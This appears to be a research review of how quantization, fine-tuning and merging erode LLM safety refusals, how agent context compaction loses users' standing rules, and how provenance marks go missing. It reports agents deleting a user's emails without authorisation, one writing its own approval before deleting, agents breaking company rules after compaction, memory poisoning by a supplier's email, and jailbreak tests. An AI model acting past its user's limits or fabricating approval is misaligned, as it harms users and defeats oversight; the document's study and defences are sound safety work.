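*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four quantization methods on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct. AWQ only rounds the weights. AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also train the model on examples to recover quality that rounding would lose. These examples were either ordinary conversations, harmful requests with harmful answers, or innocent-looking examples that teach the model to comply with anything.

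Before quantization, Llama answered 0.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test. The table shows the share it answered afterwards when the examples were ordinary conversations.

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% |

With either of the other two kinds of example, the four-bit copies answered over 70%. Scores for general helpfulness barely moved.

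In the table, the four-bit copies were about as safe as the eight-bit ones. If rounding had caused most of the damage, the eight-bit copies should have been much safer, so the extra training probably did more harm. These results are therefore closer to evidence about fine-tuning than about quantization.

For AWQ, which involves no training, the researchers used a harder test that loosened the settings controlling how randomly the model picks its words. Under these settings, the four-bit copy of Llama answered 30% to 42% of harmful requests, and the original model answered 18% to 30%. Rounding therefore added roughly 5 to 17 points. Comparing the four-bit copy with the 0.3% baseline would overstate the increase as up to 42 points.

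### Stereotypes that refusal tests miss

Ferrara tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B ranging from 16 bits per weight down to about one. At every compressed level, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and picked the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. Ferrara then asked open questions in eight languages, such as how a landlord should handle student and middle-aged tenants who are behind on rent. An AI judge from outside the Qwen family found a stereotype in about a quarter of the answers.

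This shows clearly that refusal and multiple-choice tests can miss stereotyping, but it's weaker evidence that quantization causes it. The independent judge's figures were nearly flat, at 23.8%, 26.7% and 26.6%, as the model went from about five bits per weight to one, and they don't include the uncompressed model. The figures from a smaller judge in the Qwen family rose from 4.2% to 7.8%, but its ratings didn't correlate with the independent judges' ratings. Ferrara calls the rise provisional.

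A second set of prompts, which ask the model to continue a biased text, gives better evidence of a real increase. On about 960 prompts per quantization level, the independent judge found biased continuations in 13.5% of cases at about five bits and 23.0% at under three. These results still don't show what happens between 16 bits and five, where most people's copies are.

Other studies also found new stereotypes after quantization. Ferrara reports that Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, saw three-bit quantization turn 6% to 21% of previously unbiased answers on a multiple-choice test into stereotypical ones. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how this happens in a model's reasoning. The original and quantized models both did well at identifying whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that fitted male stereotypes. On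 a sentence about a female driver, the quantized model made an error early in its reasoning and concluded that "her" could not refer to the driver.

Letting the model reason before it answers roughly halved Ferrara's stereotype rate for Qwen, as scored by the smaller judge, but made no real difference for Gemma. A developer would also have to test this remedy on each model.

### Compression that makes jailbreaks fail

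Some researchers have found that moderate compression can make a model safer. *Compressed but Compromised?* (2025) found that quantization down to four bits and removing 10% to 30% of the weights both increased resistance to jailbreaks, while heavier compression reduced it. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) found a similar pattern with 225 harmful tasks placed in ten jailbreak prompts. Light pruning raised the refusal rates of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna 1.3 but hardly changed Mistral's.

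Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) found in *HarmLevelBench* that quantizing Vicuna 13B made it more resistant to transferred attacks, which are developed on one model and used on another, but could make it more vulnerable to direct attacks. A plausible reason for the added resistance is that transferred prompts often depend on fine details of the weights, which rounding disturbs.

Greater resistance to jailbreaks may also come from refusing too much. In Kaya's experiments, a four-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. But the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, about 15% compared with 9.5% for the original. It had become more cautious about jailbreak-style writing, not necessarily better at recognising harm.

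### Why the results disagree

Kaya's study offers the best explanation so far because it tests whether the size or the exact pattern of the rounding error matters. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the quantized model is W + E. Kaya built versions W + aE, with a equal to −1, ½, 1 and 2, and six more in which random errors of the same size replaced E.

The four-bit copies of Llama and Qwen2.5 3B shifted in opposite directions. Llama's complied with fewer jailbreaks, as noted above. Qwen2.5 3B's showed no clear change on those prompts, but when Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, it continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change.

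The random errors moved the models by several points either way, but their average effect was close to zero. Doubling the real error, by contrast, roughly doubled each shift, and reversing it pushed the estimate the other way, although neither reversed result was significant by itself. At half strength, the real error cut Llama's compliance by 5.8 points while changing the text-prediction score by only 0.005 per token, about as much as in the 200-token refusal example. This doesn't fit Ferrara's assumption that rounding shifts margins at random, because a given copy has one particular error, which can push many replies the same way.

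Two copies of the same model can differ in safety even at the same number of bits. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B by 23 and 21 percentage points. Kaya's AWQ copy of the model complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy's compliance rate was 5 points lower. The two studies used different software and prompts, so both results could be right. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had already concluded from 66 quantized versions that no method was consistently the safest.

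The number of bits matters, but it is not a fully reliable guide to how quantization affects safety. None of Kaya's eight-bit copies showed a significant change in its rate of harmful replies after correction for the number of tests. The studies also agree fairly well on Q4_K_M, a popular GGUF setting of about five bits per weight. It changed refusals by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's test, as counted by the AI judge, and caused no significant shift in the two models Kaya tried. Kadadekar still rejected one of six Q4_K_M copies for other reasons. Labels can also mislead, as Ferrara found that two "2-bit" builds used 2.2 and 2.8 bits per weight.

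Evidence on whether larger models hold up better is mixed. In Kadadekar's test, AWQ and GPTQ cut refusals by over 60 points in the 1B version of Llama 3.2 but by just over 20 in the 3B version, and Ferrara's 27B model kept its refusals throughout. Hua and colleagues, who studied bias in models from 0.5B to 14B, found no consistent advantage for larger ones. A 70B model may well be more robust, but none of these studies tested a model that large.

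The measured effect on refusals also depends on the test. Plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, forced openings and multiple-choice questions measure different things, and English is often the easiest case. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested harmful requests in three languages. After GPTQ quantization, the share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83% to 79% in English, from 32% to 15% in Arabic and from 15% to 7% in Korean.

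### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can damage its refusals. The training objective partly explains this. Fine-tuning lowers the average loss on the new examples, and if those examples are, say, customer letters with no harmful requests, weaker refusals don't raise the loss.

In later results, fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals severely and sometimes only slightly. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. When the data were clean, the model gave harmful replies to 3.1% of test requests, not far above the 0.3% that Chen and colleagues measured for the untouched model on a similar test. But Chen and colleagues' QLoRA copy answered 42% after training on ordinary conversations. The methods, data and test sets differ,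 and it isn't clear which difference matters most.

Harmful replies rose far more, to 40%, when 5% of Tan and colleagues' training examples were malicious. Accuracy on general knowledge stayed within half a point. A company that trains on text scraped from a forum could include that much malicious data without knowing it.

Tan and colleagues also looked at what changes inside the model. They measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie in each layer's internal activity:

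separation = distance between the two groups' averages / typical spread within a group

Separation was high in the original model's middle and later layers. Fine-tuning reduced it in most layers, and more so when the data included malicious examples. When replies were generated directly from the middle layers, the original model refused nearly all harmful requests from about layer 20 onwards, but a model fine-tuned with more malicious data refused under 20% even at layer 30. This supports the view that fine-tuning blurs a distinction that refusals depend on. The measurement alone can't prove it, since something else could reduce both separation and refusals.

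The blurring might also explain why random changes to weights do so little harm on average in Kaya's experiments. Random changes don't tend to push harmful requests towards harmless ones, but fine-tuning on helpful answers does, because it rewards the model for treating whatever it reads as a task to complete. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both sets of results. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) is more pessimistic, listing noise in the weights, and even hardware faults, among the changes that may be enough to weaken safety training.

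### Merging with a less aligned model

Merging dilutes safety training just as it dilutes a fingerprint. If someone merges a safety-trained model in equal parts with a mathematics model that has the same base but no safety training, the merge halves the weight changes made by safety training.

Whether half is enough to produce a refusal depends on the request. For a crude bomb-making question, the safety-trained model's internal score might be 4 points towards refusing, while the mathematics model's is 2 points towards answering. If the merged model's score is the average, it is 1 point towards refusing. For a subtler request, the safety-trained model's score might be only 1 point towards refusing. If the mathematics model's score is still 2 points towards answering, the average is half a point towards answering. A quick test with blatant requests would miss this problem.

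Experiments that move weights between models suggest that averaging scores can be misleading. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes replacing blocks of weights in models without safety training with the matching blocks from their safety-trained versions. Replacing the MLP layers, which process each token separately, recovered at least 2.7 times as much refusal as replacing the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. But adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the effect of each block depends on the others.

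A merge that takes its MLP layers from a mathematics model would probably lose most refusals, even if all its attention layers came from a safety-trained model. People who merge models often try several mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark score. This selects for mathematics or coding ability without checking whether refusals survive. Judging a quantized model by its perplexity has the same problem.

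### Quantizing with safety in mind

Wee and colleagues changed the objective used in quantization. Their method rewards the quantized model for predictions close to those of the safety-trained original and penalises predictions close to those of the model before safety training, looking only at tokens where those two models differ most. The calibration data are 128 ordinary text samples, so nobody has to collect harmful requests.

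With four-bit weights and activations, the method kept Llama 3.1 8B at 60.1% on a multiple-choice safety test, compared with 62.6% for the original model and 57.5% for the best competing method. Its perplexity was slightly worse than that competitor's, at 8.41 instead of 8.29. The method also requires the model from before safety training, which developers don't always publish. In Ferrara's study, scores on this kind of multiple-choice test stayed flat while open answers contained stereotypes, so the gain in actual refusals could be larger or smaller.

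Al Hakim and colleagues instead keep the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits. They estimate how strongly each weight affects the model's behaviour on safety and fairness data, subtract its effect on general text, and quantize all but the top 60% to four bits. This averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so an 8B model takes about 11 gigabytes instead of 4, which loses most of the memory saved by quantizing every weight to four bits.

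Protecting 20% of the weights takes less memory, at 6.4 bits per weight. In one English test, the protected copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 4.8% of the requests, compared with 6.1% for the original, but it scored 2.7 points lower on the multiple-choice safety test.

With 60% protected, the share of safe replies to Arabic requests was an implausible 89%, compared with 32% for the original model. Preserving the original weights can't by itself make a copy so much safer than the original. The mix of precisions may have made the model refuse more Arabic requests of every kind, which would be a problem in a medical assistant.

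### Repairing a model afterwards

Chen and colleagues repair a copy that has already lost its refusals. They send the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, then train the quantized one to prefer the original's answers. To limit side effects, they update only the weights that matter most for safety. For a four-bit Llama 2 copy that answered 42.2% of harmful requests, the choice of how many weights to update looked like this:

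| Share of weights updated | Harmful requests answered | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |

The repair takes an hour or two on one GPU, which a company or a keen hobbyist can afford, but it needs a trustworthy reference model. Someone who quantizes a fine-tuned model has to use the version from before fine-tuning as the reference, because the fine-tuned one may already have lost its refusals.

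Tan and colleagues combine the repair with quantization. They first train a small classifier for each layer of the original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. During quantization, they adjust the scaling so that the classifiers again clearly recognize harmful requests, while the model's activity on harmless requests stays as it was. For Llama 2 7B Chat fine-tuned on data that was 5% malicious, this cut harmful replies from 40% to 8% in under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. These results are for eight-bit copies and may not hold for the four-bit copies that a user with a small laptop might run.

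### Testing the copy that people use

The simplest precaution is to quantize to eight bits where memory allows, as Kaya recommends. A 7B model then takes up about 7.4 gigabytes instead of 3.9. Otherwise, someone has to test the finished copy against the original. Kadadekar recommends always running safety tests alongside quality tests, even when quality looks normal.

The comparison should use the same prompts for both models. If b prompts change from refused to answered, c change from answered to refused, and there are n prompts in total, then

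shift = (b − c)/n, with a typical chance error of about √(b + c)/n

Kaya's Qwen test had b = 68, c = 33 and n = 562, which gives a shift of 6.2 points with a standard error of 1.8 points. With only 100 prompts and the same rate of changes, the standard error would be 4.2 points, and the tester couldn't distinguish that shift from chance.

Testers also need to know how much results vary after a harmless change. Kaya's eight-bit copies barely differ from the originals, yet the judged outcome changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions. One newly answered harmful request is therefore not enough to show that quantization damaged the model, and a developer will learn very little from checking twenty favourite prompts by hand.

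Kadadekar built a screen that takes less work than full testing and checks only how a model words its refusals. Damaged models tend to lose their standard opening phrases and give longer, more varied refusals. The screen flagged all nine dangerous copies and one borderline case for full testing, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low risk. But Kadadekar set its thresholds using those same copies, and anyone using other software would have to recalibrate it.

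*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), an opinion article, proposes that every evaluation state the precision and configuration of the model tested, and that tests include open-ended questions in more than one language. Stating the precision takes no extra work, but open-ended tests do because someone has to judge the answers. Ferrara's own judges disagreed by a factor of three or more about how many answers contained stereotypes.

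Running the refusal tests takes little compute. Someone who publishes 20 quantized versions of a model and tests each on 562 prompts, with replies of up to 128 tokens, generates at most about 1.4 million tokens, which takes about eight hours at 50 tokens a second.

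## Rules given to AI agents and lost in summarising

An agent's model keeps only its working text from one step of a task to the next. That text usually begins with a system message containing the operator's permanent instructions. The rest consists of the user's messages (including any standing rules), the model's replies and the tools' output.

### How compaction works

Tool results make the working text grow quickly. An inbox of 460 emails comes to about 157,000 tokens, and many models can read only about 128,000 at once, a limit known as the context window. The software starts compaction when

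length of the working text ≥ α × context window

where α is typically 0.9 to 0.95, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. A model then writes a summary of the session, and the software deletes the old text and continues from the summary. Some programs delete the oldest messages or old tool results instead, without summarising anything.

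The length of the summary barely depends on how much text it replaces. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one summariser reduced 10,000 tokens of agent history to about 530, and 100,000 tokens to about 630. The summary of the longer history therefore has to cover ten times as much material in nearly the same space, which leaves less room for each rule. The best open summariser tested kept about 90% of users' rules from the shorter histories and 36% from the longer ones.

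### The deleted emails

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to its user, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, TechBriefly (2026) reported. She had told the agent, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It did this well for weeks on a test inbox. When she connected it to her larger main inbox, it began deleting messages. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she described "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

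OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes this as an agent ignoring a safety rule. According to Yue, whose explanation appears on the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page, the agent lost the instruction during compaction. Her explanation fits the weeks of success with the test inbox, which was probably too small to trigger compaction.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and an inbox of 460 emails. The software compacted the text at 100,000 tokens, using the same summarising prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going." and never authorised a deletion. The researchers ran 20 sessions up to the compaction and continued each in five ways, for 100 runs. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 runs.

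The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 runs. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 runs where the rule was missing (37%). This is good evidence that losing the rule caused most of the deletions, although the 25 runs that kept it came from only five different summaries.

### How often a summary keeps the rule

The same researchers built a larger test, ConPACT, to measure how many rules survive compaction. They wrote 15 standing rules, such as "don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and added each one to the first user message of 150 long sessions, 50 of each of three kinds. Another model then judged whether the rule was still in the compacted text. Its judgments matched a person's on all 50 summaries that both checked.

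The compactors kept 17% of the rules on average, but results varied widely. Two methods, keeping the last five turns and deleting less informative words, kept almost none. The table shows the two stronger summarising models, GPT-5.4-mini, which compacted sessions of about 220,000 tokens, and gpt-oss-120b, which compacted sessions of about 100,000.

| Summarising model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
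|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |

OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, which Anthropic's lacks. The heading helped a lot in the tool-use and research sessions but not in chat. The chat sessions were made by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date. ConPACT's chat figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for a user who sticks to one subject.

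Compactors did little better with rules that people wrote for real tasks. The researchers found 126 such rules in GitHub issues that coding agents had worked on, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

Users can make a rule slightly more likely to survive summarising. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised the share of rules one summariser kept from 24% to 38%. Repeating the rule also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. Later rules survived more often in the tool-use sessions, where the same summariser kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction.

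### What agents do once the rule is gone

*Governance Decay* (Chen) measured the effect on agents' actions in 1,323 episodes, covering seven models and seven conditions. Each episode began with a rule, continued with routine work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. Software checked the final tool call for a violation, such as an email to an address outside the company, so the count didn't depend on a model's judgment.

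No model broke the rule while it was in context. After the context was summarised once, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1.

Chen then sorted the compacted sessions of five models by whether the summary still contained the rule. The models broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where it did and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These counts include tests of attacks in which an outsider deliberately causes the loss by planting text that the agent will read. When Chen gave the models no rule, they took the action it forbids 47% of the time, so losing the rule left them behaving roughly as if they had never been given it.

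These summaries were shorter than many agents use. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The 30% figure therefore better represents the risk when summaries are cut very short. But DeepSeek also broke the rule in 19 of 20 sessions with the standard summariser in LangMem, which developers use.

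### Company rules and trained refusals

Five of Chen's nine tasks involved ordinary company rules, such as buying nothing over $100 without approval or sending email only in English. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points on these tasks. It raised them by only 6 points on the other four, which involved actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logs.

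The summary may lose both kinds of rule, but a model that has lost the rule about social security numbers still has its training to guide it. Its training would not teach it that this company sends status reports through a particular channel. Emailing a contract to an outside lawyer is normal, helpful work unless a written rule forbids it. The protection from training also depends on the copy of the model in use, since quantizing or fine-tuning may have weakened its refusals.

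A developer who tests an agent only with obviously dangerous requests could therefore conclude that compaction is harmless.

### The summarising model and the acting model

The model that writes the summary can be different from the one that acts on it. Chen paired three models in every combination and ran 15 sessions on the company rules with each pair. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule.

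| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it summarised its own sessions, but it broke the rule in more than half of the sessions where DeepSeek or Claude wrote the summary. Averaged over the table, the violation rate ranged from 9% to 60% depending on the summariser, and from 29% to 55% depending on the acting model.

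Chen ran another check on GLM. The model never broke the rule when it was given the whole 5,900-token session. When it was given a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule 60% of the time. Adding the rule back to the same summary returned the rate to zero.

This matters to developers who use a cheaper model to write the summaries. They may test the acting model thoroughly but never test the summariser, although its summaries determine which rules the acting model receives.

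### Frontier agents on long tasks

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in stronger agents on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing research papers or rebuilding a program from its behaviour. They forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

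The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, use the internet or base its work on the original code. The first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Over all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 of the three rules on average, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51.

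Scores held up because the agent's progress was in files, which it could reread after compaction. The rules had appeared only in the first message. The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints. Summaries dropped 6% of the constraints on what to build, but about 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

The real sessions lost 19% of their constraints, or 24.5% according to a second judging model, compared with an average of 83% in ConPACT. The real constraints belonged to the work in progress, and over a third of them were descriptions of the product that the summary needed anyway. ConPACT's rules had little to do with the sessions they were added to. The true loss for a typical standing rule is probably between the real-session and ConPACT rates, and closer to the real-session rate for a strong summariser.

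Salle and colleagues also checked whether agents broke the rules they had lost. On the program-rebuilding task, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the summary had dropped the rule, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, among constraints that came up again, agents broke 29% of those the summary had dropped and 19% of those it had kept. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before its first compaction, so compaction can't have caused them.

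Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, likewise found no unsafe action in 90 trials of one controlled experiment. These results don't contradict Chen's, because all of Chen's sessions ended with a request to do the forbidden thing, while an agent rebuilding a file manager may never have a reason to go online. A lost rule does harm when the work leads towards the action the rule prohibited, as happened in Yue's inbox.

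### Loss over repeated rounds

Long sessions go through several compactions, and each new summary is based partly on the last one. A rule left out of one summary is therefore usually missing from later ones unless somebody states it again.

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took developers' instructions for 20 coding agents and halved their length five times in a row. They used the compaction command of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the safety rules, 53% survived the first round and 10% survived all five. If each round had kept a random 53%, only 4% would have been left. Some rules were evidently easier to keep than others, so losses slowed after the first round.

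In Chen's study, the violation rate rose from zero to 78% over four rounds. In Salle and colleagues' study, the average number of rules missing, out of three, rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. Part of that rise probably comes from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of its rules but compacted far less often than the GPT models, which therefore produced most of the later summaries.

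Summarising loses facts as well as rules. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes compressing 2,000 facts about medicines 37-fold and testing a model on 20 of them. The model answered eight correctly and reported that it no longer had the other 12. A user can discover a missing fact by asking about it, but nobody asks an agent about a rule it has forgotten, so the loss stays hidden until the agent acts.

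### Rules that fade while still in the text

An agent can also break a rule that remains word for word in its working text. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran a scripted debugging session in which models read a file of eight rules at turn 2. Three of the rules required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Nothing was deleted from the text, which never exceeded about 35,000 tokens.

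Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the required incident number. A monitor that checked only for required items would have found nothing wrong. Two of the three other models with detailed results showed the same pattern, and Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rule. Gamage used formatting rules because software can check them exactly. It is unknown whether compliance with a ban on revealing passwords would decline at the same rate.

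Fading also affected the results in ConPACT. Even without compaction, gpt-oss-120b chose the permitted action only 59% to 71% of the time when the rule was at the start of a 100,000-token text, compared with about half the time when there was no rule. When the rule was at the end of the compacted text, the rate was at least 93%. Two other models followed rules slightly more often after compaction than with the full text, although the summaries had kept less than a fifth of the rules. Using models with context windows large enough to avoid compaction would therefore not be enough to make agents reliable.

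### Memory stores that drop the limits

Many agents also save notes for later sessions. A model extracts short statements from each conversation, and software periodically merges them to save space. A note can keep the main claim but lose the words that limited it.

*Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) shows that mem0, a widely used memory system, replaced "working" with "works" in a stored note, which made something the user had described as temporary sound permanent. The loss is easy to miss because one model often kept phrases such as "for now" while changing the verb.

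The source of a claim can disappear in the same way. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes a note-writing prompt, modelled on mem0's, that tells the model not to record where a statement came from. Suppose a supplier emails an agent claiming that invoices under $500 need no approval. The agent might store only "Invoices under $500 need no approval", and a month later it can't tell that the claim came from the supplier and not the user. The prompt also forbids saving system policies, so the notes would not contain the company's real invoice rule to correct the false one.

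*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that designers optimise the merging of notes for search quality and storage cost.

*MEMOIR* (2026) proposes a safer way to merge notes. Software prompts a judging model with three differently worded questions about whether the merged note loses anything. At least two of the three answers must be favourable, or all three for important notes. The merged note must also be at least 10% shorter than the originals, which stay in an archive so that the software can undo the merge.

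### Keeping rules in the system message

Most agent software does not compact the system message. When Chen put the company rules there, compaction caused no extra violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the same rules were in a user's instruction, 45 points when they were in a stored memory and 33 points when they were in a tool's output.

An operator who knows the rules in advance should put them in the system message. But the person using the agent often can't edit it, and many standing rules come up partway through a task. Yue's instruction, for example, was an ordinary message.

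### Copying rules back unchanged

Software can instead keep a separate copy of each rule and put it back, word for word, after every compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. Agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the full text. Pinning was just as effective when the relevant rule was among 15 others.

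Wang and colleagues' inbox test was less encouraging. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of runs with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The agent may have read up to 100,000 more tokens after the reminder, giving the rule's effect time to fade, whereas Chen's sessions were short.

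A pinned rule must also make sense by itself. If a user writes "leave those alone", an exact copy of the instruction is useless once the summary has dropped the list of files it refers to. Santos-Grueiro calls this misbinding, and distinguishes it from deleting or weakening a rule.

### Extracting rules separately

Somebody has to identify the rules before software can pin them. Telling the summariser to preserve every lasting rule takes the least effort. In ConPACT's chat sessions, this instruction raised retention from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another, so most of the rules were still lost.

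Wang and colleagues got much better results by using a small model only to track lasting instructions. After each user message, the model checks for an instruction meant to last, rewrites it as one clear sentence and adds it to a list, which the software attaches to each compacted text. This kept 90% to 95% of rules in the three kinds of session, and the agent then chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time. The extra work took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

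The extractor was weakest on rules about actions, such as asking before sending, and kept 88% of them. Losing these rules does the most damage. The extractor also reads only the user's messages, so it misses rules in policy documents that the agent opens. The procedure has no step for removing rules, so a rule against deleting something might stay on the list after the user says "go ahead and delete them". The retention figures count the rules the extractor caught, so they don't show how often it turned a one-off request into a permanent rule.

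Zerhoudi and colleagues sort every line of an agent's instructions into one of five types and compress each type differently. They leave safety rules and procedures unchanged, shorten facts and preferences, and allow records of past events to be dropped. After five rounds of compression, 96% of the safety rules remained, compared with 10% under ordinary compaction.

That 96% counts only the rules that the sorting model recognised. In a separate check, one such model found 88% of the rules a person had labelled, which would put the true figure nearer 84%. The sorting model is worst at recognising rules phrased as plain facts. It recognised statements like "the patient is allergic to penicillin" as safety rules only 62% of the time, and a search for words such as "never" found none of them. About half of the safety sentences the researchers took from US drug labels have this form. Asking the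 model whether removing a line could make some action unsafe raised recognition to 90%, but slightly lowered it for rules phrased as commands.

### When the rules don't fit

A long list of protected rules may fill all the available space, in which case Zerhoudi and colleagues' software reports that it can't compact safely. When they switched that check off, the software silently dropped an average of 57% of the rules in the few cases where rules and procedures nearly filled the space.

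Santos-Grueiro recommends the same precaution. Before each action, the software should confirm that every applicable rule is in the text, and stop if they don't all fit. A second check, outside the model, should compare the proposed action with the rules. The delete tool in the inbox test had no such check. A tool that refused to delete anything until the user pressed a button would have prevented the deletions in all 30 runs, whatever the summary had left out. Such checks work for rules that software can test, such as a spending limit or a required approval. A check for "use the primary source when you cite something" is much harder to build, so rules of that kind still depend on the model reading them.

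## What a missing signal does and does not show

When a summary drops a user's rule, the agent's working text looks the same as if the user had never given one. Similarly, a picture, model or document with no safety signal may have lost its signal or never had one.

### Valid, broken and missing signals

A checker can find a valid signal, a broken signal or no signal. If a program edits a signed picture and copies the old manifest into the new file, the signal is broken, because the hash no longer matches the picture. If the program leaves the manifest out, the file has no signal, like a phone photograph that never had one.

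A broken manifest at least shows that somebody once signed something. Under the May 2025 version of C2PA's specification, a mismatch between the manifest and the picture can mean that somebody changed the picture or that the validator found the wrong manifest. Software should not display the contents of a broken manifest, and if it does, it must warn people not to attribute them to the signer. Readers may therefore never see a true statement that AI made the picture, even though it is still in the file. A forger is better off deleting the manifest than breaking it, because a broken manifest can trigger a warning and a missing one usually doesn't.

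A stripped file sometimes keeps a trace of its signal. If it still links to a manifest stored online and the server doesn't respond, the validator reports a failure instead of treating the file as unsigned. The Gemini app can also reject the manifest of a file that nobody has altered. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists unsupported versions and bugs in the signing app among the causes of an "invalid" message.

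A file can also have a valid manifest despite a gap in its history. Suppose an old editing program deletes the manifest of an AI picture, and a newsroom then signs the picture. The new manifest is valid, and the validator only adds a note that the earlier version had none. C2PA (2025) argues that people can still trust such a file based on its latest signer. That is reasonable for the newsroom's own changes, but the newsroom may not know where the picture came from.

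### How much a missing mark shows

Suppose 300 of 1,000 images are AI-made, their makers mark 80% of them (240), and no real photograph carries the mark. If 20% of the marks survive handling, 48 marked images remain. The 952 unmarked images include 252 AI images and 700 photographs, so an unmarked image has a 26.5% chance (252/952) of being AI-made. The chance was 30% before checking for a mark, so a missing mark is very weak evidence that an image is a real photograph.

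If 95% of the marks survive, only 72 of the 772 unmarked images are AI-made, or 9.3%. In general,

odds after finding no mark = odds before × (1 − m × s)

where m is the share of AI images marked at origin and s is the share of marks that survive. The factor is 0.84 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Perfect survival would still leave a probability of 7.9%, because 60 images never had a mark.

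How likely an image is to be AI-made before anyone checks for a mark matters as much as the mark itself. If 70% of the images from a certain kind of account are AI-made, an unmarked image from such an account has a 36% chance of being AI-made, even when 95% of marks survive.

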